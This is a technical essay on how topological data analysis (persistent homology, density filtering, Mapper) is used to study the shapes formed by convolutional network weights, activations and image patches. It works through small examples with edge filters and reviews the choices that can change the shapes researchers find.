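# The geometry and topology of features in the deeper layers of convolutional networks

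## Filters, activations and features as points in space

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, built as a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of numbers, called weights, over the output of the layer below. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the network's answers are good enough. If you print the first layer's trained weights as small images, many look like edges at various angles, dark on one side and light on the other. In deeper layers, the printed weights show little that a person can recognize.

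We can study a network's weights by treating each small set of them as a point in space and asking what shape the points form together. The tools come mostly from topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics that looks for connected pieces, loops and holes in data. *Studying the Shape of Data Using Topology*, a general-audience essay from the Institute for Advanced Study, states the working premise that if scientific data have a shape, insight into that shape has a good chance of giving insight into the science. The premise has held up rather well for first layers. Edge-like weights often fall along a circle, with one point for each angle, and small patches cut from photographs fill out a closed surface called the Klein bottle. Deeper layers are harder to study, partly because "the shape of the features" can mean at least four different things there.

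### Convolution on a small example

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the basic operation. A small grid of weights sits on one patch of the input. Multiply each weight by the number under it, add up the products, write down the sum, move the grid along and repeat. Take a 3 x 3 grid K and a patch P of nine brightness values, dark on the left and light on the right:

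$$K=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&9\\2&3&9\\2&2&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand column of P contributes 9 + 9 + 8 = 26, the left-hand column contributes −6, the middle column contributes nothing, and the sum is 20. A patch of uniform brightness would give 0. The mirror image of P would give −20, which most networks then turn into 0, because a standard step called ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. So K gives a large output where the image goes from dark to light, left to right, and little or none elsewhere. (Strictly speaking this is cross-correlation, and a true convolution flips the grid first. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the difference stops mattering once the weights are learned.)

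The outputs for all positions form a new grid, called a channel. The weights are the same at every position, so a vertical edge produces the same number in the top left corner as in the bottom right. *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson, 2018) uses the term homogeneity for this sharing of weights and locality for each output's dependence on a small neighbourhood.

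A colour image has red, green and blue channels, so the first layer needs three 3 x 3 grids, one for each colour, to make one output channel. It adds the three results position by position. These parts have no standard names. Dumoulin and Visin call the grids kernels. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, call the whole block of grids for one output channel a filter tensor. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, call the block a filter and each grid inside it a "spatial filter", which can be confusing. Here, a *filter* is all the weights that produce one output channel, and a *kernel slice* is the part of a filter that is applied to one input channel.

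The second layer takes the stack of channels that the first layer produced as its input, instead of pixels. A second-layer filter has one slice of weights for each channel and adds up the slices' results. The property a slice measures depends on its channel as well as its weights. Suppose one input channel holds the output of K, and the slice for that channel has the same nine weights as K. Applied to pixels, these weights measure a step in brightness, but here they measure a step in *edge response*, giving a large number where there is a vertical edge on the right of the patch and none on the left. On a channel that responds to green, the same weights pick out places where green begins.

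The region of the image behind one output number, its receptive field, also grows with depth. Two stacked 3 x 3 layers cover 5 x 5 pixels and three cover 7 x 7, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) notes. The paper introduced the VGG networks, which appear throughout this research because they use 3 x 3 slices at every depth. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three layers of a different kind that classify the image into 1,000 categories. Between groups of convolutional layers, it halves the grids' height and width by keeping only the largest value in each 2 x 2 block (max-pooling). By layer 13, one output number depends on a 196 x 196 square of the 224 x 224 image. A slice at that depth still has nine weights, but neighbouring weights apply to places 16 pixels apart.

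Simonyan and Zisserman's channel counts fix how many filters and slices each layer of VGG16 contains:

| Layer | Input channels | Filters | Kernel slices | Weights in one whole filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 192 | 27 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 576 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 | 576 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 16,384 | 1,152 |
| 5 | 128 | 256 | 32,768 | 1,152 |
| 6 and 7 (each) | 256 | 256 | 65,536 | 2,304 |
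| 8 | 256 | 512 | 131,072 | 2,304 |
| 9 to 13 (each) | 512 | 512 | 262,144 | 4,608 |

The number of slices in a layer is its number of input channels times its number of filters, so there are 3 x 64 = 192 in layer 1, 64 x 64 = 4,096 in layer 2 and 512 x 512 = 262,144 in each of the last five. Layer 1 has the weights that are easiest to interpret but by far the fewest slices, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found 192 points too few to show any significant shape.

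### Four things that can be a point

**Kernel slices.** The nine weights of a slice, written in a row, are the coordinates of a point in nine-dimensional space. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson work with these points throughout, after standardising each one by subtracting the average of its nine weights and rescaling it to lie at distance 1 from the origin. For K the average is already 0 and the length is √6, about 2.45, so its weights of −1, 0 and 1 become −0.41, 0 and 0.41. Subtracting the average and fixing the length each remove one dimension, so the standardised points lie on a seven-dimensional sphere. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson describe earlier work that put 3 x 3 patches of photographs on the same kind of sphere, which makes it possible to compare the weights with natural images.

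Slices have the practical advantage that their nine coordinates mean "top left", "top middle" and so on in every layer of every network, so a researcher with too few points can pool several networks. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson did this with 100 small networks trained on handwritten digits, which gave them 6,400 first-layer slices. However, rescaling makes a slice whose weights are all close to zero, and which hardly affects the output, count as much as a strong one. Worse, a slice on its own doesn't show which filter it belongs to or which channel it reads. Randomly reassigning the 262,144 slices of layer 9 among that layer's filters and channels would leave the cloud of points exactly the same, but the network would almost certainly stop working. The cloud therefore cannot be an account of what the layer computes.

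A filter can also be kept whole instead of being split into slices, one per input channel. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) uses the standard layout, which writes each filter as one row of (input channels) × (height) × (width) numbers. In layers 9 to 13 of VGG16, that is 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 numbers, so each filter is one point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. The row preserves which slice goes with which channel, so it contains everything needed to compute the filter's output except one added constant, the bias.

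But a layer now has only 512 points, in thousands of dimensions. Any 512 points fit inside a flat space of 511 dimensions, and 512 is a thin sample for any curved surface with more than a few dimensions. Pooling filters from several training runs does not help, because coordinate 1,000 belongs to a particular input channel, and a second run would put different channels in a different order. The distances between whole filters also depend partly on arbitrary scaling. If we double all the weights and the bias behind one channel in layer 8, and halve the layer-9 weights applied to this channel, the network gives the same answers because ReLU preserves positive scalings, but the distances between the layer-9 filters change.

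**Activations.** One can also study a layer's outputs instead of its weights. The outputs for one image form an activation vector. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) treats each input's activation vector as a point in d-dimensional space and studies the set of points produced by a whole distribution of inputs. For a convolutional layer, d depends on which outputs go into the vector. Layer 13 of VGG16 outputs a 14 x 14 grid in each of 512 channels, so taking the whole layer gives one point per image, with d = 100,352. Taking each grid position separately gives 196 points per image, with d = 512.

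Activations reflect the layers below, the ReLU steps and the input images, all of which the weights of a single layer leave out. Feeding in more images also produces more activations. The dependence on images is a drawback too, since a cloud of activations from photographs of dogs may have a different shape from one made from street scenes, even in the same layer of the same network. Ballester and colleagues sort topological work on neural networks into four groups, and the largest when they wrote was the one on internal representations and activations, which also includes studies of weights.

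The other problem is that one image contains many things, and their contributions add up in a single vector. Suppose a layer represents the angles of two edges as positions on two circles, each in its own dimensions. If both angles vary freely, the activations trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because each point on one circle can combine with each point on the other. With dozens of such contributions, each present in only some images, a simple shape could exist but be very hard to find in the raw cloud of activations.

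**Learned feature directions.** A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents. Sometimes a single channel carries it. The article *curve detectors* documents units of this kind in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google: they respond to curves over a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and texture make little difference to them. There is no guarantee that features line up with channels so neatly, and the usual tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained on the activations of the first. In the definition that *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) gives, it rebuilds each activation as a sparse combination of learned directions. In symbols,

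$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_c d_c ,$$

where the d's are fixed directions, c is large, and for any one input almost all of the coefficients z are zero. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the early layers of that network. The directions are then points whose arrangement one can study, and so are the coefficients. Fel and colleagues go a step further and learn *blocks* of directions, so that one unit can hold a small region of space and not just a line.

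Learned directions undo some of the mixing in raw activations and can recover features that no single channel carries. But the researcher then relies on a second trained model, which has its own reconstruction error and built-in assumptions about what a feature looks like. Fel and colleagues describe a tool of this kind as a hypothesis about the process that generated the activations. A tool designed on the assumption that features are lines will return lines, and may split a curved feature into several pieces.

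### Geometry, topology and dimension

"Shape" covers both geometric and topological properties. Geometry concerns distances, angles, curvature and dimension. Topology concerns only the properties that stay the same when an object is smoothly stretched or bent, without tearing or gluing, as if it were made of soft rubber, a comparison used in *A Primer on Topological Data Analysis to Support Image Analysis Tasks* (2022). The textbook *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) notes that a circle, a square and a triangle are therefore pretty much the same, and it considers topology's poor ability to tell things apart an advantage.

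The Betti numbers b0, b1 and b2 count an object's separate components, the loops in it that cannot shrink to a point, and the cavities it encloses. A circle has one component, one loop and no cavity. The surface of a ball has one component, no loop (any rubber band on it can slide off) and one cavity. The torus has one component, two independent loops and one cavity.

Topology's insensitivity to exact distances is useful for studying trained weights, because those distances differ from one training run to the next, while a loop might persist. But b1 = 1 is not a detailed description. It holds for a ring of rotating edges and would hold equally for a ring of patterns that nobody has named, so someone must still look at the points along the loop. Also, a finite set of points, taken literally, has as many components as points and no loops. To find a loop, one has to choose a distance at which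 neighbouring points count as joined or, better, try all distances and see which loops persist.

Dimension is easiest to see on the slice K from above. Let K′ be the same slice turned a quarter, with −1 in the top row, 0 in the middle row and 1 in the bottom row, and form

$$K(\theta)=\cos\theta\,K+\sin\theta\,K' .$$

As θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees, K(θ) gives an edge slice at every angle. Each slice has nine weights, so it is a point in nine-dimensional space, but θ alone determines all nine. The slices lie in a two-dimensional plane and have the same length, √6, so they form a circle. The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because a small piece of it can be described with one coordinate. "Low-dimensional structure" usually refers to a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the data have far fewer degrees of freedom than recorded coordinates.

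A feature's intrinsic dimension can be much lower than the dimension of its span. If edges at some angles had a sharper profile than edges at others, the circle would bend out of its plane and might span five or six of the nine dimensions, but one coordinate would still locate any point along it, and its topology would be unchanged. The distinction matters for methods, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, because their blocks assume that each feature stays within a flat subspace of a few dimensions, which is a stronger assumption than low intrinsic dimension.

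People in the field call a curve or surface of this kind a manifold. Strictly, a manifold is a space that looks, close up, like a piece of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, as the Earth's surface looks flat from the ground. A figure eight is not a manifold, because four arms meet at its crossing. Few people check this condition on real networks. In a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) write that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and that in practice they mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which representations appear to lie.

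The linear representation hypothesis is the older and simpler picture. It holds that each feature has one direction, and that distance along this direction represents how strongly the feature is present. Bhalla and colleagues treat this as the special case in which every manifold is a ray. It works well for a property that varies only in strength. It is awkward for the angle of an edge, because angles wrap around to where they started. Representing them as a circle requires at least two directions, and neither means much on its own.

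### What it would mean for order to survive

In the first layer the weights act directly on pixels, so an orderly arrangement of slices can be read as an orderly arrangement of features. The circle of K(θ) is also a list of the edges that the layer can detect. In deeper layers, order among the slices need not mean order among the features. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson report that the weights of convolutional layers form simple global structures at depths from 1 through 13, but their evidence concerns kernel slices, which the reshuffling of layer 9 would leave unchanged. Fel and colleagues report, from activations seen through learned blocks, that the curve detectors of InceptionV1 all read from one continuous curve manifold. Either finding could be true even if the other were false. A layer might keep a clean circle of edge-like slices but combine them in no discernible order, or its activations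 might vary smoothly along a curve while its slices look like noise. Whether the order of the first layer survives with depth is therefore a separate question for slices, whole filters, activations and learned directions.

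## How to find a shape: density filtering, persistent homology and Mapper

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson look for shapes among kernel slices in four steps. They standardise the slices, discard those in sparsely filled regions, use persistent homology to measure the loops in what remains, and use Mapper to draw the same slices as a graph. Each step involves at least one choice that can change the shape they find. Eight edge slices are enough to show how this happens.

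### Standardising the slices

Subtracting each 3 x 3 slice's average from its weights and rescaling the result to length 1 puts the slices on the seven-dimensional sphere mentioned earlier. The distance between two slices is then √(2 − 2c), where c is the correlation between their weights. This distance is 0 for identical patterns, about 1.414 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for a pattern and its negative.

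Nearly uniform slices can cause trouble here. Suppose a slice has the weight 0.509 in the centre and 0.500 everywhere else. Subtracting the average leaves 0.008 in the centre and −0.001 around it, and rescaling turns these into 0.94 and −0.12. The slice is now a full-strength "bullseye", a bright spot on a dark surround, even though the original differences may be accidents of training. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson note that the earlier study of photograph patches used only patches above a minimum variance. One could filter slices the same way, but this would add another threshold to choose.

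### Keeping the densest points

Training is partly random, so a pooled cloud of slices contains outliers. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson warn that without some thresholding by density, a very small number of outliers can make an informative model useless. They therefore use density filtration, which computes the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour. This distance is smaller where points are more crowded, so they keep only the fraction p of points with the smallest distances.

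The number k sets the size of the neighbourhood used to measure density. With k = 1, two stray slices that happen to be nearly identical look dense. With a large k, they no longer do, but small groups that may be real can also stop looking dense. A tight group of 50 slices looks dense at k = 15 but not at k = 200, because most of the 200 nearest neighbours of any slice in it lie outside the group. In the patch study, changing k from 300 to 15 changed the shape found.

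Whether a given k is large depends on the size of the cloud, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used quite different values. The table gives some of their settings for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and for VGG16. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Source of the slices | Slices | k | p | Slices kept | k as a share of the cloud |
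|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1, 100 networks | 6,400 | 200 | 0.3 | 1,920 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 in colour, layer 1, 60 networks | 11,520 | 100 | 0.35 | 4,032 | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, layer 2, one network | 2,048 | 75 | 0.37 | about 758 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, layer 2, 100 networks | 204,800 | 15 | 0.1 | 20,480 | 0.007% |
| VGG16, layer 3 | 8,192 | 100 | 0.3 | about 2,458 | 1.2% |
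| VGG16, layer 9 | 262,144 | 100 | 0.3 | about 78,643 | 0.04% |

With 100 networks and k = 200, a pattern has to appear about twice per network to count as dense, while with k = 15 it can pass even if only a fifth of the networks learned it, once each. Setting k = 100 covers a share of VGG16's third layer 32 times as large as the share it covers of the ninth, so "dense" does not mean quite the same thing in the two layers. These settings are not necessarily wrong, but they are hard to justify in advance for a deep layer, where nobody knows what shape to expect.

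### Persistent homology on eight edge slices

Persistent homology first builds a shape from a finite set of points. For a chosen distance r, we join every pair of points that are at most r apart, then fill in every triangle whose three sides are present, every tetrahedron whose six edges are present, and so on in higher dimensions. The result is the Vietoris-Rips complex at scale r. Since nobody knows the right r, we increase it from zero and record the scale at which each component, loop or cavity appears (its birth) and the scale at which it merges or fills in (its death). The barcode shows each of them as a bar from birth to death. The Betti number for a given dimension and scale is the number of bars of that dimension that cover that scale.

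Now take the edge slice K(θ), divided by √6 to give it length 1, at 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on up to 315. These are eight equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and two of them that differ by an angle Δ lie 2 sin(Δ/2) apart. There are only four different distances, so the complex changes only four times:

| Scale r | Pairs joined | b0 | b1 | What the complex looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
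| below 0.765 | none | 8 | 0 | eight separate points |
| 0.765 to 1.414 | 45 degrees apart | 1 | 1 | the outline of an octagon |
| 1.414 to 1.848 | also 90 degrees apart | 1 | 1 | a band of thin triangles around an open hole |
| 1.848 to 2 | also 135 degrees apart | 1 | 0 | triangles across the middle close the hole |
| 2 and above | all | 1 | 0 | one solid block |

The loop appears at 2 sin(22.5°) = 0.765, when neighbouring points join. The triangles that form at 1.414 each connect three consecutive points and lie along the rim, so they leave the loop open. The first triangles to reach across the centre, such as the one with corners at 0, 135 and 270 degrees, form at 2 sin(67.5°) = 1.848 and fill the loop. The barcode therefore has one bar for loops, from 0.765 to 1.848, and eight bars for components, of which seven end at 0.765 and one never ends.

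A theorem about circles confirms these numbers. In *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, Adamaszek and Adams (2015) consider n points evenly spaced on a circle, each joined to its k nearest neighbours on either side. (This k is unrelated to density.) The complex has the topology of a circle when k/n is between 0 and 1/3. For eight points, 1/8 and 2/8 are below 1/3 and 3/8 is above it, so the loop is present when first and second neighbours are joined and vanishes when third neighbours are added.

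For the complete circle, they show that the loop survives until r reaches one third of the circumference. They measure distance along the arc. A third of the way round is 120 degrees, and the straight-line distance between points 120 degrees apart is 2 sin(60°) = √3, about 1.732. This is the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in the circle. Eight points overshoot this value slightly because no three of them are exactly 120 degrees apart. The theorem gives the bar for any number of evenly spaced points:

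| Points on the circle | Birth | Death | Length of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.414 | 2.000 | 0.586 |
| 8 | 0.765 | 1.848 | 1.082 |
| 9 | 0.684 | 1.732 | 1.048 |
| 24 | 0.261 | 1.732 | 1.471 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 1.753 | 1.690 |

More points bring the birth down towards zero but leave the death near √3. Birth therefore depends on how well the sample covers the loop, and death depends on how wide the loop is. This gives a rough yardstick for standardised slices. If the densest ones really fill a circle of rotating edges, the barcode should contain a bar that starts low and ends around 1.7. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson apply the usual rule that a long bar is real and a short one is probably noise, but "long" has no fixed meaning without a comparison like this one. (Units vary too. Some authors join points at distance 2r, which halves every number above.)

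Bars at large scales need care because the complex can have holes that the data do not. In the row of the first table where the eight points lose their loop, the complex has become a three-dimensional sphere, the surface of a four-dimensional ball. With nine points, the same theorem gives two enclosed cavities at r = 1.732, although a circle has no cavities. For the complete circle, Adamaszek and Adams find a sphere of dimension 3 at scales just above √3, then spheres of dimension 5, 7 and so on, until no holes remain. A researcher who counts cavities to look for a surface could mistake a cavity that exists only in the complex for evidence of one.

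Several theorems support the method. Adamaszek and Adams cite Hausmann's theorem that, for a smooth closed shape and a small enough r, the complex has the same topology as the shape, and Latschev's theorem that the same holds for the complex of a sufficiently dense finite sample. *The connectivity of Vietoris-Rips complexes of spheres* (2024) explains that the barcodes of ever denser samples also converge to the barcode of the shape. *Stability of 2-Parameter Persistent Homology* (Blumberg and Lesnick, 2020) restates a theorem that small errors in the data change a barcode only slightly. For example, if every slice moves by at most 0.05, pairwise distances change by at most 0.1, so the ends of the circle's bar move by at most 0.1.

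These results don't provide a table for looking up a shape from its barcode. Adams, Carvajal and colleagues (2025) report in *Vietoris–Rips complexes of ellipses at larger scales* that the circle is still the only non-trivial closed shape of this kind whose complexes are known at every scale. Even a slightly stretched circle behaves differently. By the formulas they quote, an ellipse 1.4 times as long as it is wide (with a shorter half-axis of 1) keeps its loop until a scale of about 1.956, then encloses a cavity until about 1.974. Nobody has worked out the number corresponding to √3 for the Klein bottle.

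### What a few outliers do

If we add one bullseye slice to the eight edges, it lies 1.414 from each of them because its correlation with each is zero. When r reaches 1.414, the bullseye connects to every point on the circle at once and closes the hole, like the top of a tent. The bar now runs from 0.765 to 1.414, so one outlier among nine points shortens it by 40%.

Adding four more slices, halfway between the bullseye and the edges at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, distorts the barcode much more. These slices divide the hole into four smaller ones, which triangles already cover at r = 1. The barcode then has four short bars, from 0.765 to 1, instead of a single long one. Anyone reading it would conclude that there was no significant loop, although the eight edges haven't moved.

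The stability theorem does not help, because it bounds the change by the distance from the old cloud to the farthest new point, and a distance of 1.414 allows almost any change.

Density filtration helps if k suits the data. With only the bullseye added and k = 2, the second neighbour is at 0.765 for each edge slice and at 1.414 for the bullseye. Keeping the densest eight of the nine points (p = 0.89) removes the bullseye and restores the full bar. At k = 3, however, all nine points tie at 1.414. At k = 6, the bullseye's distance is still 1.414, but each edge slice's sixth neighbour is across the circle, at 1.848, so the filter would keep the outlier and remove an edge. In general, a large k favours points in the middle of the data, which is where an outlier does the most damage to a loop.

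With all five outliers, k = 2 fails as well, because the stepping-stone outliers are as close to their neighbours as the edges are to theirs. In practice, the method works because the same features recur across networks. Suppose ten networks each learn all eight edges, while each of the five outliers appears only once, giving 85 points. With k = 5, each edge slice has a fifth-neighbour distance of zero, because it has nine identical copies, while every outlier's is at least 0.765. Any p up to 0.94 then removes all the outliers, and the bar again runs from 0.765 to 1.848. Real copies would not be identical, but the stability theorem covers small differences between them.

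If p is too small, the filter discards parts of the shape itself. Suppose a sample covers the whole circle and has no outliers, but the edges at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees appear ten times each and the diagonal ones only three times each. Filtering with k = 5 and p = 0.75 then leaves only four clumps, and the loop's bar runs from 1.414 to 2, little more than half its length with all eight directions present.

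### Alternatives to a hard cut-off

Instead of discarding sparse points, one can let them in late. The distance-to-measure of a point is the root mean square of the distances to its k nearest points in the cloud, counting the point itself:

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}$$

Anai, Chazal and colleagues (2018), in *DTM-based Filtrations*, use f to delay each point. In the simplest version of their method, a point enters the complex at scale f(x) and then grows a ball around itself, and two points join when their balls touch. Unless one ball swallows the other first, this happens at

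$$t=\frac{f(x)+f(y)+\lVert x-y\rVert}{2}.$$

For the eight edges and one bullseye, with k = 3, f is 0.625 for every edge slice and 1.155 for the bullseye. Neighbouring edges join to form a loop at 1.008, and triangles across the middle fill it at 1.549, giving a bar of length 0.541. The bullseye cannot join anything before 1.597, after the loop has been filled. Without any delays, the eight clean points would give a bar from 0.383 to 0.924 on this halved scale, also 0.541 long, so the outlier did not shorten the bar. Anai and colleagues show the same effect with 300 points on a circle and 50 scattered over the square around it. In their example, the delayed barcode stays close to the clean one, unlike the ordinary barcode.

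This version adds little computation, because a density filter also needs nearest-neighbour distances and the complex is no larger than before. (Anai and colleagues say that the exact filtration by the distance-to-measure function takes far too much computation in most cases.) The researcher still has to choose k, which Anai and colleagues express as a fraction m of the cloud. They prove a bound on the damage outliers can do, but it is loose. If 1% of slices lie off a dense circle of edges and m = 0.1, one term of the bound is about 0.45, more than half the clean bar's length of 0.87, so the theorem does not rule out the loop vanishing. *Topological Learning under Sparsity through Huberized Distance Functionals* (2026) also notes that a few very remote points can still have a large effect, because f averages *squared* distances. This affects standardised slices less, since no two of them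 can be more than 2 apart.

Two-parameter persistence varies density and scale together, which avoids choosing one density threshold. Blumberg and Lesnick argue that if a cloud has structure at several densities, there may be no single threshold that shows all of it, and that a barcode computed at one threshold does not show at which other densities the same feature exists. In the nine-point example with k = 2, the strict threshold gives a loop that lasts from scale 0.765 to 1.848, and the loose one, which admits the bullseye, gives a loop that lasts from 0.765 to 1.414. A researcher who sees both results can tell that the loop belongs to the dense part of the data.

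This removes the choice of p but still requires choosing k. A construction called degree-Rips removes k as well, by keeping only points with at least a given number of neighbours within the current scale. It still does not recover this loop, because at scale 1.414 the bullseye has eight neighbours and each edge slice has five, so every threshold that excludes the bullseye also excludes the circle.

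The main drawback of using two parameters is that persistent homology no longer splits into simple bars, so there is no barcode. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (Botnan and Lesnick, 2022) explains that the natural replacement is in general far too complex to use. Researchers use partial summaries instead, such as the Betti number at each pair of density and scale values, or ordinary barcodes along straight lines through the plane of the two parameters. The program RIVET displays both.

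The other drawback is the amount of computation. To find loops among n points, an ordinary Vietoris-Rips complex may need a number of triangles that grows like n³. For the 1,920 slices from the digit networks, that is already about 1.2 billion triangles. Full degree-Rips grows like n⁴, although computing it on a coarse grid of densities and scales brings this back to n³. Blumberg and Lesnick described it as practical for hundreds of points. *Nerve Models of Subdivision Bifiltrations* (2024) still lists relatively heavy computation as a limitation of some of the main two-parameter methods. The 78,643 slices that remain after filtering in VGG16's ninth layer would need heavy subsampling first.

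The theory is also weaker for degree-Rips than for some two-parameter constructions that are harder to compute. Blumberg and Lesnick tested degree-Rips on 475 points from a ring, with and without 25 extra points in the hole. The two results looked clearly similar, but their general stability theorem gave no useful information about the pair.

No published study appears to have applied distance-to-measure or two-parameter persistence to the weights of a trained network. Topological work on weights has mostly used simpler tools or studied different objects. *Neural Persistence* (2018) adds a network's connections in order of weight size, so its components are groups of connected neurons, not clusters of similar slices. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) treats each neuron's incoming weights as one point and follows the resulting point cloud through 22 training checkpoints,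 but it uses ordinary Vietoris-Rips complexes. For kernel slices, distance-to-measure seems the easier of the two methods to try, because it needs the same nearest-neighbour search and the same size of complex as the existing studies.

### Mapper

A barcode can show that a loop exists, but not which patterns lie along it. Mapper is better suited to finding those patterns. Ballester and colleagues describe Mapper as the more qualitative of the two approaches when applied to neural networks, and persistent homology as the more quantitative.

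Mapper starts from a lens, a function that gives each point a number. It covers the range of the lens with overlapping intervals and puts the points into bins, one for each interval, so a point whose value lies in an overlap goes into more than one bin. It clusters the points in each bin separately, draws a node for each cluster, and connects two nodes if their clusters share a point. With two lenses, the bins are overlapping rectangles.

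For the eight edges, the lens can be the position along a line through the centre of the circle at 22.5 degrees, halfway between two of the edges. Its values are −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92, twice each. We use three intervals, from −1 to 0, −0.5 to 0.5 and 0 to 1. Within each interval, two points are in the same cluster if a chain of steps, each shorter than 0.8, connects them. The left and right intervals each hold four consecutive edges, which form one cluster. The middle interval holds two edges from the top of the circle and two from the bottom, which form separate clusters. Each middle cluster shares one point with the left cluster and one with the right, so the graph is a square, with four nodes and one loop.

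Resolution is the number of bins, and gain sets the fraction by which they overlap, 1 − 1/gain. The example has resolution 3 and gain 2, or 50% overlap. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson mostly use resolution 30 and gain 3, or 67% overlap, so a typical point falls into about three bins along each lens. Too few bins can hide a loop. With resolution 2 and gain 3, the eight edges give two nodes joined by one line.

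The clustering distance matters as much. Below 0.765, every point in the example is its own cluster and the graph breaks into disconnected pieces. From 1.848 upwards, the top and bottom of the middle bin merge and the loop disappears. Mapper shows the loop only at distances between 0.765 and 1.848, the same interval as the bar in the barcode. Persistent homology covers every distance and records the whole interval, while a Mapper graph depends on one choice. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson make that choice with a fixed rule in Ayasdi's commercial software.

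They also have to choose the lenses and the way of measuring distance. Before clustering, they divide each of the nine coordinates by its variance. Their lenses are the first two principal components, the directions in which the cloud spreads most. They say that their results carry over to other lenses they tried, but they kept these partly because they "often gave the best-looking graphs". Choosing lenses by appearance is risky when the question is whether a clean shape exists at all, though it is a natural way to choose a picture.

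The graph is easy to interpret because each node is a known set of slices, so one can average them and print the result beside the node as a small image. In the graphs for the digit networks, the edge shown in these images rotates as one moves around the graph. Using two lenses often produces what Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson call "carpets", filled sheets whose shape merely reflects the use of two lenses. They consider these topologically uninteresting and look instead at how many slices each node contains. A "circle" in such a graph is a ring of nodes that contain many slices, and the sheet may have no actual hole.

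Mapper also lacks the theorems that support persistent homology. A version of the construction for continuous spaces has guarantees about how closely the result approximates the original, but Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson wrote in 2018 that Mapper itself did not yet have any, although people were working on them. Without a result like the stability theorem, a small change in the slices or the settings could in principle create or destroy a ring in their graphs. For the first layer of the digit networks, they therefore computed a barcode from the same filtered slices, and it had one long bar for a component and one for a loop.

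## The known shapes: edges and lines in image patches and first-layer filters

The loop in the digit networks' first layer had a precedent in two earlier studies of photographs. They found that small image patches cluster around a circle of edges and, under a finer density filter, around a surface that also includes lines. Researchers know fairly well what shape to expect in these patches and in first-layer weights, so both are the natural standard for judging deeper layers. This standard is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests, because some first layers do not show the circle at all.

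### Four million patches

Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, started from 4,167 photographs. They cut 5,000 random 3 x 3 patches from each, took the logarithm of every brightness value, and kept the 1,000 patches with the highest contrast, about 4.2 million in all. To measure contrast, they took the 12 pairs of pixels that share a side, squared the difference within each pair, added up the squares and took the root:

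$$\lVert x\rVert_D=\sqrt{\sum_{i\sim j}(x_i-x_j)^2}$$

They then subtracted each patch's average and divided by its contrast. After a change of coordinates, this puts the patches on a seven-dimensional sphere.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson later standardised kernel slices in nearly the same way, but divided by ordinary length instead of contrast. For the edge slice K, length and contrast are both √6, since six neighbouring pairs differ by 1 and the other six are equal. A vertical line with columns 1, −2, 1 has length √18 but contrast √54. So at equal length, a line has 1.73 times the contrast of an edge, and a bullseye has 2.12 times. Selecting by contrast therefore favours fine patterns, and distances between patches also give fine patterns more weight than distances between slices do. The spheres of standardised patches and slices have the same topology, but a setting of k and p that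 works on one may not work on the other.

Some selection is hard to avoid because, as *From Loops to Klein Bottles* explains, nearly constant patches would otherwise dominate the statistics. Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that people's eyes settle on high-contrast regions. But the cut-off can affect the shape. Turow and Perea (2026), in *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow*, studied 3 x 3 patches of optical flow, the arrows that show how each pixel moves from one video frame to the next. Nearly all of the 1% of patches with the highest contrast lay near a family of circles separate from the surface that earlier researchers had proposed for the top 20%.

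Lee and colleagues first showed that the patches are very unevenly spread, without using a model of what they should look like. They divided the sphere into 17,520 cells and found that half the patches fit into cells that make up less than 6% of its volume. The fullest cells contained blurred edges, so Lee and colleagues modelled an ideal edge as a straight boundary between a light and a dark region, with each pixel recording the average brightness over its area. Two numbers describe such an edge, its angle and its distance from the centre of the patch, so the ideal edges form a surface. Half of the real patches lie within 26 degrees of this surface, a region that covers 9% of the sphere.

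This is a strong concentration, but 26 degrees is not very close, since no point on the sphere is more than about 60 degrees from the surface. The density of patches at short distances is better evidence. Below about 10 degrees, it is roughly proportional to the distance to the power −2.5, so it keeps increasing all the way to the surface. The patches are also spread unevenly along the surface, and horizontal and vertical edges are the most common.

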